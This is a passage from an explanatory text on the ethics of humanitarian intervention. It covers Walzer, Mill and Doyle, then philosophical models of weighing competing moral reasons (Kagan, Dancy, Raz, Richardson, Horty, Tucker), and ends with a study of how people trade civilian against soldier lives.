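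- **Massacre and enslavement.** Foreign powers may stop a government that is killing or enslaving its own people. In 1980 Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers of people, and mentioned the millions of refugees who fled what is now Bangladesh before India intervened there in 1971.

Walzer based the presumption on the "fit" between a government and its community. Foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its people accept their government, so they must assume that it governs by its people's traditions unless the lack of fit is "radically apparent". This assumption restricts only foreigners. A tyranny that they must not invade may still be illegitimate to its own citizens, who are free to rebel.

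Walzer's critics, Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban, complained that he had put the rights of states above those of individuals. Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed only at a tyrant could deprive people of rights that the tyrant had already taken. Walzer answered that the people still have a right to decide whether and when to rebel. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and then made explicit commitments about the future government to win broader support before their victory in 1979. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, they would not have had to make these commitments.

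The Nicaraguan example also explains why Walzer gives little weight to rebels' requests for help. He accepted in principle that rebels with clear majority support could invite a foreign army, but thought that by the time they could show such support they would no longer need its help. This seems too optimistic about what popular support can achieve against tanks and aircraft, though it is a fair warning to governments that treat a few exiles as if they spoke for a nation.

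Walzer invented a case to separate a community's claim to non-interference from the harm of war. An imaginary Algeria has an authoritarian religious government with deep roots in its culture, and women there live under the authority of men. Sweden has a chemical that, if put into Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, and they would feel no loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it, because Algeria's religion and politics have value for the Algerians.

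Most readers will agree that using the chemical would be wrong, as they may about the nurse who puts powder in her neighbour's water. But the chemical changes each person's beliefs without consent, and that would be wrong even if the Algerians had no claim as a community. The case therefore does not show that a foreign power would wrong them by taking a milder measure, such as threatening sanctions until women could vote. It also does not show that outsiders would be wrong to curb a husband's authority over an Algerian woman who already rejects it and would lose none of her own beliefs.

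### Overriding and disregarding non-intervention

Michael Doyle, an American scholar of international relations and former adviser to the United Nations, thinks Walzer made too little of Mill's distinction between reasons that are outweighed and reasons that do not apply. In the 2010 Carnegie Council interview *Michael Doyle on Nonintervention and the Responsibility to Protect*, he used *override* for cases where other reasons outweigh non-intervention. He used *disregard* for cases where its basis, a people's determination of its own affairs, is missing, so these cases fall outside the duty's scope.

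| Situation | Mill in 1859 | Walzer in 1977 | Status of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A people rebels against its own rulers | Stay out, as a general rule | Stay out | In force |
| Another country's regime gravely threatens one's own | May intervene | Treated as self-defence | Overridden |
| A civil war drags on with great loss of life | Neighbours may impose a compromise | No separate exception | Overridden |
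| A nation fights foreign rule | Reasons for staying out are absent | May intervene | Disregarded |
| A foreign power has already joined the war | May help the right side | May help the other side | Disregarded |
| A government massacres its people | Not discussed | May intervene | Disregarded |

The distinction affects what an intervening power may do. In a deadlocked civil war, both sides are still struggling over how to govern their country, and outsiders who intervene override their claim to settle that question themselves. The outsiders should therefore stop the killing and arrange a compromise without choosing the winner. A government that is exterminating part of its population is not engaged in such a struggle, so outsiders may have to remove it.

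Doyle recognises that overriding reasons are open to abuse, because almost any government can describe its neighbour as a threat. He argues in the 2009 article that the case for intervention should go beyond Walzer's three exceptions but needs better criteria than Mill's for judging when intervention will do more good than harm.

In 2005, the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the responsibility to protect. Under this principle, governments must protect their people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states may act if they fail. The Assembly left any use of force to the Security Council. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the government responded badly, the French foreign minister asked whether the principle applied. Doyle told the Carnegie Council that many observers thought it did not, because the government was incapable and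 was not harming its people on purpose. Aid eventually arrived with the government's consent, which removed the objection to foreigners entering the country.

Doyle would also limit the methods of an intervention with a good cause. States should not use force when milder means would work as well. He regarded intervention in Kosovo in 1999 as a reasonable response to likely ethnic cleansing, but thought the intervening states should have accepted more risk to their own forces instead of bombing from a great height, which shifted the risk to Serbian civilians. He would apply similar limits to sanctions. International law leaves most sanctions to each state's discretion, but cutting off trade with a dependent country can do as much damage as a blockade.

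Doyle thinks that a state that intervenes to stop a genocide must help to rebuild the country so that its people can govern themselves. Nardin shows in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* that Walzer's later work takes up related questions, including who has a duty to intervene and whether that duty extends beyond rescue. A government that kills its people loses its claim to non-intervention, but the survivors keep theirs. Foreign troops who run the country for a year override the survivors' claim, even if most of the survivors are glad that they came. The interveners can therefore owe the survivors help with rebuilding, even though they were entitled to disregard the government's claim.

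## How competing duties are weighed, 1990 to the present

Doyle's distinction between overriding a duty and disregarding it assumes that some reasons outweigh others, as do the theories of Ross and Thomson. The word "outweigh" comes from the balance scale, where the pan holding the heavier object goes down. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have disagreed about how closely moral reasons resemble objects on a scale.

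### Adding up weights

In the simplest model, each duty has a fixed weight, and the side with the larger total wins. Suppose a council is deciding whether to stop a fast. If saving a life weighs ten, sparing the family grief weighs two, and the duty of non-interference weighs seven, the council should stop the fast, because twelve is more than seven. Ross's balance rule also compares totals, but he let the stringency of a duty vary from case to case.

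The weights of reasons, like physical weights, can be added together only if nothing is counted twice. Chris Tucker points out in *The Weight of Reasons* (2025) that a phone's weight plus its processor's weight is more than the phone weighs, because the processor is inside the phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives a moral parallel. The fact that shooting Vic would cause pain is a reason not to shoot, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but the weights of these reasons can't be added together because both concern the same pain.

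Heat and rain are a harder case. Each may be a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools the runner. A common reply is that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so one should count only the misery. A council that follows this advice would not count the danger of a fast and the doctors' alarm about it as separate reasons for a ban. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker 2022) defends the scale against such objections.

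In *The additive fallacy* (1988), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised the way philosophers often test whether a factor matters morally, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In James Rachels's pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, while Jones, who came to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches him drown. Both men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan objected that such arguments assume a factor makes the same difference everywhere, which would be true if factors always added up, but they may combine in other ways. For example, killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting him die, even if killing is much worse than letting die in other situations.

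Suppose the man in version B, who wrongly thinks long fasts are harmless, has a claim of weight two against an hour's delay and a claim of weight twenty against confinement. If his mistake halves any such claim, it removes one unit from the claim against delay and ten from the claim against confinement. Someone who considered only the delay would conclude that the mistake hardly matters.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* recalls Moore's earlier, similar warning that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A knife and fork, for example, may be very useful together though each is of limited use alone. Kagan's objection shows that we cannot assume a reason will weigh the same in one case as it did in another, but it does not show that reasons have no weight.

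### Dancy's holism

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case, be irrelevant in another, and count against it in a third. This view is called holism. Its opponents, atomists, hold that a feature that is a reason in one case is an equally strong reason in every other.

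A promise is usually a reason to do what was promised, but perhaps not if someone extorted it. A person's enjoyment of something is usually a reason to help him do it, but if he enjoys humiliating people, his enjoyment is a reason not to help. Some holists reject this example. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* illustrates Dancy's view with a bluffing game, where the fact that a statement is a lie may count in favour of making it. McNaughton's example of the card game Cheat supports only the weaker claim that this fact is sometimes no reason either way.

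According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely endorsed argument for holism concerns special relationships. In one example, a mother can save either her daughter Christy or two other children. Most people think she may save Christy. Their relationship does not put another life at stake, so holists say that it makes Christy's life a weightier reason for her than for a stranger.

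Atomists can answer by describing reasons more fully. If the reason is that one promised *freely*, an extorted promise is no exception, because it never provided that reason. This reply resembles the specificationist view of rights and has a similar drawback. A complete description of the reason has to mention everything that could have prevented it from counting, and it is odd to say that part of a woman's reason to return a book is that nobody threatened her when she borrowed it.

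Particularism, the view that no finite set of principles could describe how reasons depend on context, doesn't follow from holism, though Dancy thought it did. The principle that promises count unless someone extorted them, for example, allows the same feature to count in one case and not in another.

### Opposing a duty and weakening it

If holism is right, a fact can affect a duty without being a reason against it. A *disabler* stops something from being a reason, and an *attenuator* weakens a reason. An *enabler* lets something be a reason when it otherwise would not be, and an *amplifier* strengthens one.

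| Fact about the fast | Role | Effect on the neighbour's duty not to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| It may kill a woman who has chosen it | Opposing reason | The duty keeps its weight, but the danger may outweigh it |
| It is the centre of her worship | Amplifier | The duty is more stringent |
| A man has chosen it without knowing the danger | Attenuator or disabler | The duty is weaker, or does not apply until he knows |
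| The person fasting is a small child | Disabler | There is no duty to let the child decide |

One can tell these roles apart by asking whether the fact would favour interfering even if there were no duty against it. The danger to the woman's life would, but the man's false belief would not, since nobody has a reason to restrain people merely because they are wrong about something. His belief matters only because he is in danger and it weakens his claim to be left alone. A fact can also have both roles, as when a call for help cancels a duty to stay out of the caller's affairs and gives a reason to act.

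Disabling a duty does not by itself justify interfering. Suppose a man with dementia fills his room with string. He may no longer be able to decide such things, so his claim to decide may be weak, but if the string harms nobody, his nurses have no reason to take it away.

A reason can also stay in force while another reason forbids anyone to act on it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the forbidding reason *exclusionary*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man promises his partner that he will think only of their daughter when he spends his bonus. He would still enjoy an expensive espresso machine, but he may not buy it for that reason. Disgust at private conduct has a similar status in Ten's reading of Mill, because society may not act on it. Excluding reasons in this way can require people to act against the balance of reasons. Raz welcomed this result,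 but his critics think it shows the idea is flawed.

John McDowell thought that the demands of virtue silence opposing reasons. If it would be gluttonous to eat a third doughnut, its taste gives a virtuous person no reason at all to eat it. If the same holds for interference, a parent whom the neighbour rightly stops has no remaining claim and is owed nothing. But if the parent's claim was almost strong enough to prevail, it is hard to see why it should vanish.

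### Freedom to do wrong

The presumption of liberty suggests that freedom always counts for something, so arresting a kidnapper is good but has one small drawback, the loss of his freedom to kidnap. On the additive picture, if each kidnapper's freedom to kidnap weighs one unit and the victim's claim weighs five hundred, a gang of 501 people may take her, which is absurd. An atomist could avoid this by adopting Thomson's view that small gains to many people never justify infringing a serious right. A holist can say more simply that the freedom to kidnap weighs nothing.

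In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue what is good. He still opposed imprisoning people for harmless wrongs, because prison also takes away their freedom to do worthwhile things.

This seems too narrow. Suppose a man spends his evenings writing spiteful remarks about his neighbours in a diary that nobody will ever read. He is using his freedom badly, but a neighbour who secretly replaced his ink with water would wrong him, even if he remained free to do anything worthwhile. Waldron's example of the rowdy demonstrators suggests the same conclusion. A claim that covered only good choices would also let everyone else judge whether a choice was good before deciding whether to respect it.

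The weight of liberty therefore seems to vary, but not simply with how good the choice is. Liberty has no weight when the choice would violate someone else's right, but it may still have considerable weight when a wrong choice violates nobody's. An atomist can also permit the arrest and protect the diary, by saying that the relevant freedom is the freedom to act within one's rights, and that this freedom always has the same weight in otherwise similar cases.

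### Richardson's alternative to weighing

In "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), the American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed settling conflicts between principles by making them more specific until they no longer conflict in the case at hand. He wanted to avoid relying on a sense of which principle is weightier. People make a principle more specific by adding clauses about who may do what, to whom, when, how and why. The more specific principle must remain a version of the original, and people should choose it because it fits best with the rest of what they accept.

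Suppose a council accepts that it should let parents raise their children in their own religion and that it should protect children from serious harm. These principles conflict when a parent makes a child fast. The council can specify the first principle to read, "Let parents raise their children in their own religion, by means that do not threaten a child with lasting injury." This removes the conflict, and the council may stop the fast.

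The obvious objection to specification is that it hides the weighing. The council could also have removed the conflict by deciding to protect children from serious harm unless the harm results from their parents' worship. It presumably chose otherwise because it thought the child's safety mattered more than the parent's authority, which is the judgement that specification was meant to replace.

Richardson can answer that the council has other grounds for its choice. If it already forbids parents to overwork their children, whatever their beliefs, an exception for dangerous fasts would fit badly with its other rules. This argument gives the parent something to dispute, unlike a bare statement that safety weighs more. But a community that gives parents great authority over work, schooling and medicine could allow such fasts and be just as coherent. Choosing between two coherent sets of principles,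 or deciding how much risk of injury is too much, still requires a judgement about what matters more.

Richardson's method also shares the specificationists' difficulty in explaining moral debts. Once the principle is narrowed, the parent has no overridden claim for which the council might owe an apology.

### Horty's default logic

John Horty, an American philosopher, used a logic that does not need numbers to describe conflicts between reasons. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), he adapted a method for drawing conclusions that further information may overturn. For example, people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is also a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion but still think that birds generally fly.

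A *default* is a rule that leads from a fact to a conclusion, such as "if Tweety is a bird, conclude that Tweety flies." The fact is then a reason for the conclusion. A *priority order* ranks some defaults above others. In simple cases one works out the result in three steps:

1. List the facts and find the defaults that apply to them.
2. If two of these defaults have conflicting conclusions and one ranks higher, the higher default defeats the lower.
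3. Draw the conclusions of the defaults that remain undefeated.

Three defaults are enough for versions A and C of the fasting example.

| Default | If this is a fact | Conclude | Version A: an informed adult fasts | Version C: a parent makes a child fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A competent adult has knowingly chosen the fast for herself | Do not stop the fast | Applies | Does not apply |
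| Danger | The fast threatens the life of the person fasting | Stop the fast | Applies | Applies |
| Upbringing | A parent has chosen the fast for a child | Do not stop the fast | Does not apply | Applies |

Suppose the order puts Choice above Danger and Danger above Upbringing. In version A, Choice and Danger conflict. Choice defeats Danger because it ranks higher, so the neighbour should not stop the fast. In version C, Danger and Upbringing conflict. Danger defeats Upbringing, so she should stop it.

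The logic also distinguishes a duty that is defeated from one that does not apply. In version C, Danger defeats Upbringing, but Upbringing still applies, so the parent may still be owed an explanation, whereas Choice does not apply to the child. Horty also allowed some defaults to exclude others from consideration. If the woman in version A asks her friends to feed her once she becomes confused, her request can exclude Choice at that point, leaving nothing to weigh against Danger.

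However, the results depend on how the defaults are ranked. A hard paternalist who ranks Danger above Choice gets the opposite answer in version A by equally valid reasoning. If neither default outranks the other, there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which the neighbour stops the fast and one in which she does not. The ranking need not be arbitrary, because Horty also let people use further defaults to argue for one order over another. But someone has to supply the premises of those arguments, which will include moral judgements.

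A ranking also leaves out degrees. In the basic system, lower-ranked defaults cannot combine to defeat a higher-ranked one, however many there are. This suits someone who thinks no number of annoyed neighbours could justify closing a prayer hall, but not someone who thinks several moderate dangers together might justify a short delay. Choice, as stated, also protects the woman equally against an hour's examination and a month's confinement. Treating them differently would require separate defaults for mild and severe interference, each with its own place in the ranking.

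### What permits an act and what requires it

Philosophers have recently asked whether a reason has only one weight. Tucker argues that it has at least two. Its *justifying weight* is how good it is at making an act permissible, and its *requiring weight* is how good it is at making a permissible act required.

Tucker's example is a person who could go out to dinner or use the money to feed five hungry children for one meal. Most people think her enjoyment makes it permissible to go out. But she isn't required to go, even if the money could feed only one child. Her enjoyment therefore counts much more toward making the dinner permissible than toward making it required. Tucker proposes to measure the difference by asking for the largest number of children she could otherwise feed with the dinner still permissible, and the largest number with it still required.

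With two weights, an act is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative. Suppose the neighbour in version C could rescue the child, but the father has threatened to attack her if she tries. The numbers are invented.

| Consideration | Favours | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's life | Stepping in | 100 | 100 |
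| The neighbour's own safety | Staying out | 150 | 5 |
| The father's claim to bring up his child | Staying out | 20 | 20 |

If the weights on each side add up, the neighbour may rescue the child, because the 100 units for stepping in outweigh the 25 that would require her to stay out. She may also stay out, because the 170 units that justify staying out outweigh the 100 for stepping in. If each reason had only its justifying weight, the case for staying out would be stronger by 170 to 100, and it would be wrong of her to rescue the child at her own risk, which is absurd. Without the father's threat, only 20 units would justify staying out, and she would have to step in.

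This explains how someone can be entitled to interfere without being obliged to. Feinberg's hiker may break into the cabin to save his life, but he does not wrong the owner if he stays outside. A government can have enough reason to stop a massacre abroad and still be permitted to stay out if many of its own soldiers would die. Daniel Muñoz adds that one act is better than another if more requiring weight favours it. By this measure, the neighbour's rescue is the better choice, by 100 to 25, although she may decline.

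A comparison between two options may also change when a third becomes available. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a woman who has promised to meet a friend at a café passes a burning building with a child inside on her way there. She may stand by if saving the child would burn her severely. She may break her promise in order to save the child, but not merely to stand and watch. Avoiding burns is a strong reason to stand by *rather than save the child*, but no reason to stand by *rather than go to the café*, since she would avoid them there too. Likewise, a neighbour who says that confronting the father is too dangerous has given no reason for failing to telephone a doctor.

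The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different explanation of why people often have more than one permissible option. Reasons can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is weightier but they are not exactly equal. Suppose that beating up Jerry is the only way to save five lives. If his right and the five lives are on a par, beating him up and refraining are both permissible, and they may remain so if the number rises to six, whereas one more life would upset an exact equality. Parity suggests another answer to Alexander's complaint about arbitrary thresholds, since a right might give way gradually, with a range of cases in which one may either respect it or infringe it. The range would still have ends, though, and a defender would have to address where they lie.

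In *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons*, Tucker argues that parity solves only one of the paradoxes that arise if each reason has a single weight. Parity has trouble explaining how a neighbour's heroic rescue of a child can be optional. If rescuing the child is morally better than staying out, there seems to be more reason to do it, so the two acts are not on a par. A theory that gives each reason a single weight then implies that she must rescue the child.

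The distinction between the two weights is controversial. Sergio Tenenbaum worries that it would let people switch arbitrarily between options. Berker makes a more basic objection in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*. He denies that one can define a reason's weight by the conditions under which an act is permissible or required overall, or by saying that the reason pushes the act towards being permissible or required. He also argues that proposals for combining the two weights lead to wildly implausible verdicts about what to do.

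Berker's objection to the definitions is serious for Tucker, who uses definitions of this kind. Whether a dinner is permissible depends on everything that matters in the case, so its permissibility measures the enjoyment's contribution only indirectly. But the neighbour may still either rescue the child or decline, and a theory that gives each reason a single fixed weight has difficulty explaining why, so anyone who rejects the distinction needs another explanation.

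### An experiment on moral trade-offs

Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people weigh moral considerations consistently. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested 1,745 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants read about a country that is certain to win a war. If it fights only the enemy's army, millions of soldiers from both sides will die. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save more lives than it took. Participants chose, according to what they *felt* was morally right, to sacrifice none of the civilians at risk, all of them, or in most scenarios some number in between.

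Each person judged 21 scenarios twice. The number of soldiers at risk varied from two to seven million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In one set, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war.

The study tested a suggestion by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene that the emotional alarm people feel at harming innocent people is absolute, so the mind cannot weigh it against the number of lives saved. If so, people should choose one extreme or the other. But 71 per cent of the participants compromised at least once, sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers. Of those, 85 per cent did so three or more times in a set, so these were probably not slips.

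Guzmán and colleagues used a test from economics to measure consistency. Someone who treats option X as better than Y in one scenario should not treat Y as better than X in another, either directly or through a chain of other choices. A person could break this rule up to 152 times in each set of scenarios. Simulated people who answered at random broke it a median of 61 times. Depending on the set, 71 to 78 per cent of participants never broke it. Even among those who compromised, 58 to 64 per cent never broke it.

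The compromises are hard to reconcile with simply adding up lives, each with a fixed weight. Under that method, if sacrificing one more civilian does more good than harm, sacrificing the next one does too, so the total is always highest at an extreme. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a different formula to the average answers, in which each additional life saved in a group adds less than the one before. Rounded slightly, the formula for an option's value is √(a × civilians spared) + √((1 − a) × soldiers saved), where *a* is the weight of civilians. They estimated *a* at 0.61 when the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians opposed the war, and at 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers. The table applies the formula to a scenario with three million civilians and six million soldiers, and compares it with a fixed weight of 0.61 for each civilian and 0.39 for each soldier.

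| Civilians spared, soldiers saved (millions) | Fixed weights | Fitted formula, conscripts | Fitted formula, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1, 4 | 2.17 | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0, 6 | **2.34** | 1.53 | 1.10 |

Under fixed weights, the preferred option is to sacrifice every civilian. Under the fitted formula, it is to sacrifice two million civilians when the soldiers are conscripts and one million when they are volunteers. This difference fits holism as a description of how people judge, since the same life counted for more or less depending on who had chosen to take part.

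Greene replied that his theory does not rule out people making compromise judgements. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that no version of the theory explains why the compromises were so consistent. Their argument is stronger than Greene's for the war scenarios, but those scenarios concern killing, and people may weigh liberty against health differently.

Consistency does not show which balance is right. The 367 participants who made the same extreme choice every time in both sets passed the test perfectly, but some always spared the civilians and others always sacrificed them, so they cannot all have been right. The compromises might also rest on a mistake. Many philosophers would say that the sixth million lives matter as much as the first, but the fitted formula gives them less value. When civilians had supported the war, their weight fell to 0.49, as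 if their support partly cancelled their claim not to be bombed. But supporting a war is not the same as consenting to die in it, and whether that support should count against them is a moral question that the participants' answers do not settle.
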